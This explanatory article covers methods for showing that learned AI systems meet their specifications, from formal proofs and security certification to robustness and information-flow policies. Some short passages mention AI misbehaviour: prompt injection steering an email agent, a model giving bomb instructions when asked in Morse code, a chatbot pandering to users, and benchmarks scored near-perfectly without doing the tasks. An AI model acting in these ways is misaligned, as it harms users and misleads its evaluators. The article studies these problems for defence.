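# Showing that learned AI systems meet their specifications: methods and assurance frameworks

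## What it means to show that a learned system meets its specification

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Examples include image classifiers, large language models and the software that recognises pedestrians for a self-driving car. Showing that such a system meets its specification means producing evidence, before release where possible, that it does what a written statement requires and nothing that the statement forbids. Engineers already produce such evidence for the conventional software in aircraft and cars. Most AI developers instead rely mainly on searching for failures and correcting the ones they find.

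### A sorting routine and an image classifier

Sorting a list of numbers is a task with a short and exact specification. In Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on proving programs correct, it fits on one line. A function f is a correct sorting algorithm if, for every list l,

> f(l) is a permutation of l, and f(l) is sorted.

Both halves are necessary. A routine that always returned the empty list would satisfy only the second half, and a routine that returned its input unchanged would satisfy only the first.

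Insertion sort, the method in the chapter, sets the first number aside, sorts the rest and then inserts the number where it belongs. The first step of the proof is to show that inserting a number this way into a sorted list leaves the list sorted. Since the empty list is already sorted, it follows by induction that the output is sorted for an input of any length. A similar argument shows that the program neither loses nor duplicates any number. The proof covers infinitely many lists and doesn't require running the program.

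The approach also works on code that people would want to use. In *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, Beckert, Sanders and colleagues proved that a 900-line Java sorting program is correct. The program sorts large inputs 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as the standard Java library. Its specification took 8 lines. The proof took about four person-months, about 2,500 lines of annotations to guide the proving software, and a million proof steps, of which people carried out about 4,000 by hand. While working on the proof, the team found and fixed a bug that kept the program from halting on an array containing one value many times.

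Now suppose the task is to find the pedestrians in a camera picture. Nobody has a formula that defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Engineers have a collection of pictures that people have labelled, and the labels define the right answer only for those pictures. Perception tasks clearly illustrate Appel's concession in *Verified Functional Algorithms*, a textbook volume on verified sorting and similar algorithms, that nobody can even specify the correct behaviour of many programs.

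### How training separates a system from its requirements

A neural network is a long formula, arranged in layers, with many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the arrangement of the layers (the architecture) and a loss function, which measures how wrong an answer is. A training program then repeatedly feeds labelled pictures through the network, computes the loss, and shifts every weight slightly to lower it. The engineers measure the network's performance on a second set of pictures, change the architecture or the settings, and train again. When they are satisfied, they test the network once more on pictures they have held back. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that the company's researchers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that result.

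Conventional safety-critical software has documented links between requirements and code, which this process lacks. Under DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, engineers refine each broad requirement into low-level requirements precise enough that a programmer can write the code from them without further information. They also record a trace between the code and its requirements, which can be as simple as a comment above a function giving the number of the requirement it serves. Traces help engineers find code that serves no requirement, which may do something nobody wanted, and requirements with no corresponding code, which somebody probably forgot to implement.

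Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the equivalent of each of these documents in the development of a network. They argue that the middle of the chain is generally missing, and that the reason lies in the tasks more than in the networks. If engineers could break "recognise pedestrians" into subproblems precise enough to code, they would write the code themselves. They turn to a network where that decomposition has failed. The substitutes that Aravantinos and Diehl propose are these:

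| Conventional software | Software with a trained network |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | The same |
| Software architecture and low-level requirements | Training data, network architecture, training settings |
| Source code | Hand-written code for the architecture, plus the weight values |
| High-level tests | Validation and test sets, on which nobody expects a perfect score |
| Low-level tests | None |

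The second row matters most. Low-level requirements describe what each part of a program is for. Training pictures and a list of settings are enough to produce the network, but they don't explain what any part of it is for.

This leaves open what a requirement should be traced to. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) asks whether, for a car that must stop for crossing pedestrians, the requirement should be traced to particular parts of the network or to the million training images of people crossing the road. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), engineers can trace a requirement to training data and test cases, but typically not to the elements of the model that deal with it. They can therefore show that the system handles individual examples correctly, but not that it meets the requirement in general. They can add tests or narrow the requirement to cases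 the system is known to handle, though narrowing it may make the system less useful.

OpenAI's researchers have come close to tracing a requirement to a specific part of a network. They trained small language models with most of their weights forced to zero, then cut each model down to the smallest circuit that could still do a given task. One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit they found detects the opening mark, records its kind and copies that to the end. It did the job with the rest of the model removed, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. However, these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the technical paper on the method, reports that keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a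 challenge. Tracing is harder in ordinary networks, where most neurons seem to do many jobs at once.

### Specification, validation, verification, assurance

In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities for AI safety. The resulting document, the Singapore Consensus, adopts a sequence from conventional safety engineering: specify, validate, design and implement, then verify.

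A specification is a statement of what a system must or must not do, precise enough that one can judge whether a given behaviour meets it or breaks it. Validation is the work of checking that the specification captures what people want, and verification is the work of checking that the system meets the specification. The Consensus attaches a question to each, "did I build the right system?" for validation and "did I build the system right?" for verification. Assurance is justified confidence, resting on evidence that others can inspect, that the system meets its specification. (The Consensus applies the word more broadly, to the whole process of finding out whether a system performs as intended.)

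A system can pass verification and still be the wrong system if its specification is flawed. For example, a chatbot trained to give answers that users approve of may learn to meet that specification by pandering to each user's opinions. Validation takes some thought even for sorting. One can define "sorted" by comparing neighbours in the list or by comparing every pair of positions, and the textbook asks students to prove that the two definitions agree.

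*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* updates the earlier document. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*, the new edition covers risk management in more depth for autonomous agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent's specification has to cover its actions and their effects as well as its answers.

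A checking method is sound if it never declares that a property holds when it does not. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of its kind. Testing every input is both sound and complete if the function has finitely many inputs. Testing a thousand inputs out of a billion and declaring the function correct if they all pass is unsound. A checker that returns "unknown" in hard cases can be sound without being complete.

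### Finding no failure and explaining why there is none

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible share of them in its working life, but its users wanted every one to be right because they could not know in advance which ones they would need. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal errors but can never show that there are none, and that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the mechanism's internal structure rather than treat it as a black box. This requirement is hard to meet for neural networks because engineers cannot read their internal structure.

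Looking for failures and finding none is therefore different from explaining why failures of this kind are absent or rare, because the result depends on where people looked. The 2025 Consensus cites a model that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release. Developers have run into the same limit with more serious risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recounts that several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models might help novices develop weapons.

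Reactive practice means finding failures and correcting them one by one, before or after release. Its best-known form in AI is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail. Constructive assurance means building up the second kind of claim before release, by design, measurement, proof or argument.

Proof and testing complement each other. Trying to prove a program correct can expose bugs, and tests can check the assumptions on which a proof depends. Beckert and colleagues mention, for example, that researchers who set out to verify TimSort, a sorting routine in the standard Java library, found a bug in it.

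The line between testing and proof is not sharp either. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing every input of a finite function amounts to a proof. If one can prove that a program treats all the inputs in a class alike, a single test settles the whole class, though proving that the class is uniform is the hard part. Testing a random sample of inputs supports a weaker claim about how often the system fails, provided that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the sample. Tests can therefore be positive evidence that a system meets its specification if there is a stated reason, beyond the failure to find bugs, to expect the untested inputs to behave like the tested ones.

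### Why methods for ordinary software do not carry over unchanged

Computer scientists have verified conventional programs and circuits for decades. *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry whose original version dates from 2016, explains why they cannot apply the same tools to a neural network. In the article's account, a verification tool needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. It determines whether the system has the property in that environment and, if not, typically produces a counterexample. The article identifies five challenges in doing this for learned systems, using the running example of an automatic emergency brake with a camera and a neural network that detects obstacles.

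One difficulty is modelling the environment. A device driver interacts with its surroundings through a well-defined interface, but a car in city traffic meets an unknown number of road users who may do almost anything. If the model lets them do anything, a crash is always possible and the verification tool produces too many false alarms. If the model assigns probabilities to their behaviour, someone has to estimate these from data, and the estimates may be wrong.

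It is hard to write a specification for a network that detects pedestrians, because nobody can define a pedestrian formally. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggest starting with a requirement on the whole vehicle, that it keep a minimum distance from every object, and working back to what the network has to get right for the vehicle to meet that requirement.

The learned component is very large and has very many possible inputs. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^(1,000 × 600 × 3) forms, a number with more than four million digits, while Dijkstra's 2⁵⁴ has 17 digits. The networks in the paper's examples had up to 60 million parameters, and current language models have billions.

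The fourth challenge concerns the engines, the programs that settle logical questions automatically and made it practical to verify chips and software. A car with a learned component combines logic with probabilities and continuous motion. The general verification problem for such systems is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Engineers usually handle large systems by verifying the parts separately and combining the results, but this requires a specification for each part, and the perception part may not have one.

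The last approach is correct-by-construction design, in which engineers choose the data, the network's structure and the training method so that the result provably satisfies the specification. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry judged this to be at an early stage. They describe runtime assurance as a partial substitute, in which a monitor watches the learned component during operation and a simpler, verified controller takes over when something goes wrong.

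None of the five rules out verifying learned systems, but they usually limit a result to a narrower property, a smaller network or a simplified environment, and the reader has to find out which.

### Three questions for every kind of evidence

When a method is used to show that a learned system meets its specification, it helps to ask what claim the evidence supports, what assumptions the claim depends on, and how large a system the method can handle.

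The claim about the Java sorter is that it correctly sorts every array of up to 2³¹ − 256 whole numbers, keeps every element, and always halts. Beckert and colleagues assume that the computer never runs out of memory, and anyone who relies on the result must also trust the proving software. The sorter is 900 lines long. A good test score for a pedestrian detector supports only the claim that it labelled a certain share of the test pictures correctly. Expecting the same share on the road means assuming that the road looks like the test set. Engineers can compute such a score for a network of any size, as long as they can run it.

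## What software security learned about patching and proving

For about fifty years, developers of conventional software have both repaired security flaws one at a time and tried to build systems without them. Their task is easier than AI developers' because people wrote the code and others can read it. Neither approach has made software secure in general, but there is a long record of what each can achieve and how much work it takes.

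### How developers handle a known flaw

Vulnerability management is the routine of recording, ranking, patching and disclosing known security flaws. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went through every step in 2014. A computer connecting to a server could send it a short message, state the message's length and ask for the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and private keys. A Google engineer and the Finnish security firm Codenomicon independently found the flaw two years after OpenSSL released the faulty code.

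After a flaw is discovered, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives it a single identifier in a public list. Heartbleed is CVE-2014-0160. Analysts then score the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score combines how easily an attacker can reach and exploit the flaw with the harm to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Heartbleed scored 5.0 (medium) under the version then in use and 7.5 (high) under its successor. The score doesn't estimate how likely an attack is.

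The developers write a patch, which for Heartbleed added the missing length check, and publish it with a description of the flaw. Whoever finds the flaw usually keeps it secret until then, often for up to 90 days, so that attackers don't learn of it before there is a patch. Publication also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new and work out how to exploit machines whose owners haven't installed the patch.

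### Penetrate and patch

Security engineers have criticised this routine since the 1970s under the name "penetrate and patch". Each repair removes one flaw but reveals little about how many remain. Two months after Heartbleed, OpenSSL's developers patched CVE-2014-0224, which let an attacker positioned between two computers force them to use weak encryption keys. That flaw had been in the code since 1998, and repairing Heartbleed would not have led anyone to it.

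A long list of repairs may mean that few flaws are left, or that the product has many. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, makes this point about fuzzing, the practice of running a program on large numbers of random inputs. The number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends as much on how reliable the program is and how thoroughly earlier testers have searched it as on how good the fuzzer is. A long list of patches to an AI model is ambiguous in the same way.

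One can sometimes estimate how many flaws remain by comparing independent searches. Suppose one team finds 50 flaws, another finds 40, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found a quarter of the second team's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all flaws, there are about 200 in total. The teams have found 80 between them, so about 120 remain. But this calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are hard for everyone to find, the total is larger, and the searches give the least information about those flaws.

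### Certifying products and describing processes

Governments wanted better evidence before they bought a system. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. It sorted systems into classes from D, for minimal protection, to A1. An A1 system needed a formal model of its security policy, a formal design specification, and an argument that the design respected the policy, but it did not need a proof about the code itself.

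Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced the Orange Book. The vendor writes a security target, a document that lists the product's security claims and the conditions under which they hold. A licensed laboratory checks the claims at one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). At EAL1, the laboratory mainly tests the product's functions. EAL4 adds a review of the design and the development process, EAL5 and EAL6 require partly formal descriptions of the design, and EAL7 requires a formally verified design. The level measures how closely the laboratory examined the claims, so a product with narrow claims can hold a high level and still be easy to attack in ways the claims don't cover.

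Gernot Heiser (2019), who helped build the verified kernel described below, argues in *Verification and seL4* that the scheme's lower levels are of little practical use for operating systems. He also considers the scheme effectively dead in the defence sector of the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking states. He adds that authorities rarely revoke a laboratory's licence, which encourages laboratories to compete by lowering their standards. The US scheme has since moved from numbered levels to fixed lists of requirements for each type of product, while the European Union has adopted its own certification scheme based on Common Criteria.

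Other frameworks cover how an organisation works. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) began as a survey of what large firms do about software security, such as reviewing designs and training programmers. A firm can compare its own activities with other firms' activities. Synopsys's *BSIMM15* (2025) covered 121 organisations. The next edition covered 111 organisations and 91,200 applications, according to BriefGlance's *AI and Regulations Redefine Application Security Priorities in BSIMM16 Report* (2026). The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), from the US standards agency NIST, instead recommends practices under four headings: prepare the organisation, protect the software, produce well-secured software, and respond to vulnerabilities.

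SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) covers only where a piece of software came from. The build system produces a signed record of the source code and the steps that turned it into the finished program. Users can then detect whether someone swapped or altered the program on its way to them. A program built from source code containing Heartbleed would still have a valid record, because the record doesn't certify that the source code is free of bugs.

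The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers both products and processes. Manufacturers must assess a product's risks, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and handle new ones throughout a support period. They may assess their own compliance for most products, but riskier categories can require an outside assessor.

| Framework | What it judges | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | A product | Tests and design documents, with formal models at the top | Replaced by Common Criteria |
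| Common Criteria | One version of a product | A laboratory's check of the vendor's claims | Latest edition 2022; EU scheme in use since February 2025 |
| BSIMM | An organisation's activities | Interviews with the organisation | 16th edition, February 2026 |
| SSDF | A producer's practices | The producer's own records | Version 1.1 from 2022; draft of 1.2 in December 2025 |
| SLSA | How one program came to be built | Signed build record | Version 1.2, November 2025 |
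| Cyber Resilience Act | A product and its maker's handling of flaws | Technical file, with outside assessment for some products | Reporting duties from 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |

None of the six requires a proof that the code meets its specification. A product certificate also covers a single version, while patching keeps changing the product. Even a small change can do a lot of damage, as Shaw (2026) recalls in *Correctness, confidence, and context*. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a flawed update to a configuration file, and 8.5 million Windows machines failed. The company had validated its most recent code release that February but treated the configuration update as mere data.

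### A kernel with a proof

The best-known attempt to do better than patching is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that runs with full privileges and keeps other programs apart). In 2009, its developers announced that they had proved that the C code does what its specification requires.

They wrote the specification in the logic of Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. The abstract version describes what each kernel operation does without saying how. For example, when the kernel has to pick which program runs next, the abstract version allows any program that is ready. A second, executable version settles the method, a search through queues in order of priority. The C code carries out that search with pointers and arrays. The team then proved that each version refines the one above it. In outline, they defined a relation R between the states of the two versions and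 showed for every possible step that

> If R(s, σ) holds and the lower version can go from s to s′, then the higher version can go from σ to some σ′ such that R(s′, σ′) holds.

Together, these steps prove that the abstract specification allows every behaviour of the C code. The proof makes no assumptions about what user programs do, so it covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. Therefore, no system call can crash the kernel or trap it in an endless loop, as long as the proof's other assumptions hold.

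Donaldson reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and its refinement proofs have about 165,000 lines, or 19 lines of proof for each line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including 9 spent on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, puts the cost at about $350 a line and says this is too high for most systems. The seL4 team cited an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 a line for EAL6 certification, which would come to $87 million for their kernel.

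The main verification of the C code also uncovered 144 defects, in addition to 16 found earlier through student projects and work on a version for another processor. Most were simple mistakes, such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

Changing a verified program can take a lot of work. The team took a day to add a system call that combined existing ones, and less than a week to adjust the proof. But adding a new kind of single-use permission, which changed less than 5% of the code, broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and verifying it again took about a person-year.

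The 2009 proof of the seL4 microkernel assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, about 1,200 lines of start-up code and some assembly code were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe later proofs that the binary code correctly implements the C code and that the kernel enforces its access rules. These proofs still assume that the hardware is correct. In 2018 researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which read secret data through side effects of how processors speed up their work. A proof about a simplified model of the processor doesn't rule out such attacks.

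Size is the other obstacle. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* draws on a study of the seL4 proofs to conclude that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If engineers can divide a specification of size S into k independent modules of equal size, the total effort falls by a factor of k, because k × (S/k)² = S²/k. Ten modules would therefore take a tenth as much effort as one undivided system. This only works if the modules really are independent, so the system's designers use seL4 to enforce the boundaries between them.

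### Random programs against a verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves like the source, so it can be compared with unverified C compilers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a 40,000-line program that writes random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two compilers disagreed, at least one was wrong, and with three or more, the majority usually showed which.

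The hard part was generating programs with only one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as letting a signed number overflow, after which a compiler may do anything. It lists another 52 cases where a compiler may choose among several results. Csmith had to avoid these, or at least keep them from affecting the output, while still producing complicated code. Each program finished by printing a checksum of its variables, so a changed checksum revealed a bug.

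Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others, including compilers that engineers routinely use for safety-critical devices. One version of the widely used compiler GCC produced code that treated 1 as greater than 255. GCC's developers classed 25 of the bugs as serious enough to block a release.

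Csmith at first found wrong-code errors in the parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. But it did not find the errors that turned up in the middle stages of every other compiler, where most optimisation happens. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes Yang and colleagues as reporting that by early 2011 a development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

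The result is strong because the testers were trying to break CompCert with a tool that had broken every other compiler they tested. But Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory, so the tests don't show how CompCert handled those. CompCert also needed about 32,000 lines of proof for some 6,000 lines of compiler, according to Donaldson.

### Where verified systems still fail

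Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, investigated what goes wrong in systems that have been proved correct. They spent more than eight months on three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several computers keep copies of the same data. The proofs covered the protocols the computers use to agree. The researchers read the code, disrupted the network and the file system, and checked whether bugs known from unverified systems also appeared in these.

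They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's server, for instance, treated each network read as a client's whole request and crashed when it received only part of one. Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but its shim layer sent packets in a way that could lose or duplicate them. A repeated packet could then overwrite newer data with older data.

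Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could cause the tools to accept an incorrect program. The last two were in specifications. IronFleet's specification didn't guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once, even if the network duplicated it.

The components with the bugs were typically a few hundred lines long, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. This is encouraging because it shows testers where to look, and the team built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed bugs elsewhere. Still, they found many protocol bugs in the records of mature systems without proofs. The proofs seem to have removed the kind of error they addressed, and the remaining errors were in the assumptions.

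### Removing one class of flaw from Android

Most developers will never write 19 lines of proof for each line of code, but a memory-safe language gives them a much weaker guarantee for much less work. Heartbleed was a memory-safety flaw, in which a program reads or writes memory outside the area meant for it. C permits this. In Rust, the compiler tracks which part of a program may use each piece of memory, rejects programs that break the rules, and adds checks that array accesses stay within bounds. The compiler also rejects some harmless programs, so the method is incomplete, but programmers don't have to write a separate specification or proof for each program.

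Google began writing new Android code in memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old code alone. In September 2024, the company reported that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The yearly number of these flaws fell from 223 to fewer than 50, so their share didn't drop merely because other flaws became more common. Google's explanation is that old code grows safer as people find and fix its flaws. It estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, so changing the language of new code removes most of the problem.

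In November 2025 Google reported that memory-safety bugs had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities. Engineers had by then found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and they caught it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. Google's engineers also withdrew Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and spent 25% less time reviewing the Rust changes.

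These are Google's figures about its own product, and no experiment randomly assigned programmers to languages. Google was also improving its testing over the same years, and attackers have had longer to study the C code. But it is hard to attribute a thousandfold difference to such causes alone. Programmers can switch off some of Rust's checks in blocks marked "unsafe", and the one potential vulnerability was in such a block. Rust also doesn't prevent logic errors. It would have stopped Heartbleed from leaking memory, but the other OpenSSL flaw, which came from accepting a message at the wrong moment, could have occurred in any language.

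### When finding flaws becomes cheap

AI systems have made software flaws much easier to find. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), Mozilla reported using Anthropic's AI model Mythos to discover 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, of which only 3 warranted CVE identifiers. The rest weren't necessarily harmless, since Mozilla often groups many internally found memory bugs under one identifier. The Alliance expects that average criminals will soon have abilities that once required the resources of a state, if they don't already.

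Whether better tools for finding flaws favour attackers or defenders depends on which flaws each side finds. Suppose a product has N flaws, an attacker can find a fraction p of them, and the defender has already found and patched a fraction q. If the two search independently, the attacker can expect to find N × p × (1 − q) unpatched flaws. With 200 flaws, p = 5% and q = 50%, that is 5. If better tools raise p to 40% and q to 90%, it becomes 8, so the defender is worse off despite having patched 80 more flaws. If q rose to 95% instead, it would be 4, and the defender would be better off. Since both sides may use similar tools, their searches probably overlap, which helps a defender who searches first.

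Even when flaws are easy to find, somebody still has to confirm each report, write a repair that breaks nothing else, and get it onto every machine. This work may become the bottleneck for a team that receives hundreds of reports at once. Prevention lowers N, which reduces the attacker's finds and the defender's repairs in the same proportion. Using a memory-safe language is therefore more worthwhile than it was when an expert needed months to find a flaw.

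Proofs may also be getting easier to produce. Donaldson left formal methods for fuzzing about a decade ago because proofs did not scale. He now thinks language models may change this, because they are good at writing proofs that conventional software can check. So far, his account is evidence of promise more than of finished systems.

### Whether anyone can measure security

Software security's record bears on two recent arguments about what developers should do for AI. One is in *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which studies the security of learned systems. It argues that benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored test tasks, cannot measure whether an AI system is secure. Publishing a benchmark contaminates it, because the tasks can end up in training data. The institute cites Berkeley researchers who got near-perfect scores on eight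 prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing a single task. A model can also be good at security tasks, such as finding bugs in other people's code, and still be easy to attack.

The institute compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when specialists concentrated on buffer overflows (a memory-safety flaw) and on breaking into finished systems. They later moved to analysing code and designs, and then to using BSIMM to compare firms' practices. The institute recommends a similar course for AI, with good assurance processes and cleaner training data, but warns that even these measures won't produce a security meter. In his post *On AI Security* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the institute's report good.

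The compiler study supports the case against benchmarks. All the compilers that Csmith broke had test suites, and Yang and colleagues concluded that fixed suites are inadequate for controlling quality. The case for process is weaker, because BSIMM records what firms do, and a firm can do all of it and still ship a product full of flaws. The strongest results in the record came from direct evidence about the software itself: a proof about a kernel, a proof about a compiler, and a language that excludes a class of errors. Gary McGraw, a co-founder of the institute, recommends the process approach and once sat on the board of Cigital, the company where BSIMM took shape, according to the notice for a talk with the same title (McGraw, 2026).

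Android's figures measure the rate of one kind of flaw in one body of code, and managers can act on them. They don't measure security as a whole, so they don't refute the institute's main claim. The institute's preference for process makes most sense for properties that nobody can yet specify, which may include most properties of a learned system.

### Confidence that software is fit for its purpose

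Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave *Correctness, confidence, and context* as a conference keynote in July 2026. She proposes that engineers stop treating correctness as the universal goal and ask how confident they are that a system is fit for its purpose. The answer depends on how the system is used. A failure that a person would notice and fix at little cost needs less prevention than one in an automatic system where lives are at stake. She adds that detecting and repairing a problem is sometimes cheaper than preventing it.

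To keep track of the evidence she suggests replacing the specification with a "credential", a set of entries with four parts: an attribute, its value, how credible the value is, and where it came from. Filled in from the cases above, two entries might read:

> ⟨kernel calls return, always, high, machine-checked proof⟩
> ⟨wrong-code errors, none found, moderate, six processor-years of random tests⟩

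Engineers would then consult a "field guide" that lists what each assurance technique covers, costs and requires, and choose the combination that gives enough confidence for the money. No such guide exists, and Shaw describes writing one as an open problem. She suggests combining entries of different strength within a credential by borrowing techniques from systematic reviews, which weigh studies of varying quality and combine their evidence. She doesn't work through an example, such as how much confidence a proof and a test of the same program should give together.

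Her idea of "good enough" is harder to defend in security. A rare fault may be acceptable when it occurs by chance, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it every time. The comparison between repair and prevention also depends on what each costs, and AI is now changing those costs.

Shaw's emphasis on context, however, fits the evidence well. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found came from false assumptions about networks, tools and users. Her own example is a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the computer was required to leave all controlled variables as they were. The engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought this meant the settings in their program, including the position of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the valve had opened, the computer left it open, and the reactor overheated. The code met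 the requirement as the programmers understood it, so a proof based on their understanding would have succeeded.

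## Writing a specification for a learned system

The reactor's programmers misread a written requirement, but developers of learned systems often have no written requirement for most of what the system does. The specifications they do have range from formulas about a network's inputs and outputs to long documents in ordinary English. It is easy to judge whether a behaviour satisfies a formula, but the formulas cover little of what people care about. The documents cover much more, but readers disagree about what they require.

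### Advice for an aircraft on a collision course

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a large table of scores for possible manoeuvres, and researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table in much less memory. Each network takes five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The aircraft follows the advice with the lowest score.

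In 2017 Stanford researchers wrote ten properties that these networks should have. Each consists of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. One of them covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

> If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians. Verification software can determine whether such a statement holds for every combination of values in these ranges.

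The property is only a stand-in for what people want, which is for the aircraft not to collide. It doesn't specify which way to turn or ensure that the turn is sharp enough. A network could ignore its inputs and give "strong right" a score of 0, "clear of conflict" 1,000 and everything else 2,000. It would have the property above and another of the ten, which caps the score of "clear of conflict" at 1,500 when the intruder is distant and much slower. But it would keep the aircraft turning hard right forever. The researchers wrote a property that rules this out by requiring "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away, but they applied it to only one of the 45 networks.

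### Asking that the answer stay the same

Since nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, researchers who study image classifiers often use a property that doesn't mention the right answer. Local robustness means that the classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. For a classifier f, a picture x and a distance ε, it requires that

> for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

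The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is often the largest change to any one colour value in the picture.

A classifier that labels every picture "pedestrian" satisfies this formula for every x and every ε but is wrong about every picture of an empty road. Researchers can also require that f(x) match the label a person gave to x. They then assume that all the pictures near x deserve the same label.

This assumption fails where a small change should alter the answer. Suppose x and y are two medical scans, one with a faint tumour and one without, and they differ by no more than 2ε. The scan halfway between them is within ε of both. If f is robust at x and at y, it must give all three scans the same answer, so it is wrong about x or y. Engineers also cannot require robustness at every possible picture, because any picture can be turned into any other in steps smaller than ε, and the classifier would have to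 give them all the same label. They have to choose which pictures the requirement covers and within what distance, and these choices need as much justification as the formula.

### Which text may decide what

Some useful specifications concern where information goes. An AI agent that reads web pages and sends emails is open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page to make the agent do something its user didn't want. A policy against one form of this is that text from an untrusted page may not choose the recipient of an email. If u stands for the user's instructions, w for the text of untrusted pages, and r(u, w) for the address the agent writes to, the policy is

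> r(u, w) = r(u, w′) for all u, w and w′.

Security specialists call this kind of property noninterference. It doesn't require defining a malicious instruction, but people still have to decide which sources are untrusted. Software around the model can enforce it even if the model is easy to fool.

This property is also a stand-in, because an attacker's page could still influence the body of the email, for instance by putting a false bank account number in a message to the right person. The policy also blocks some things that users want, such as emailing a restaurant at the address on its website, because the recipient's address has to come from the website. The designers could let the user approve such an address, but this would complicate the policy, and users may approve without looking.

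### Why "do no harm" has no agreed formula

It would be convenient to replace all these narrow rules with a single prohibition on harm. A natural attempt at a definition compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise:

> Action a harms person i if U_i(outcome of a) < U_i(outcome of the default action).

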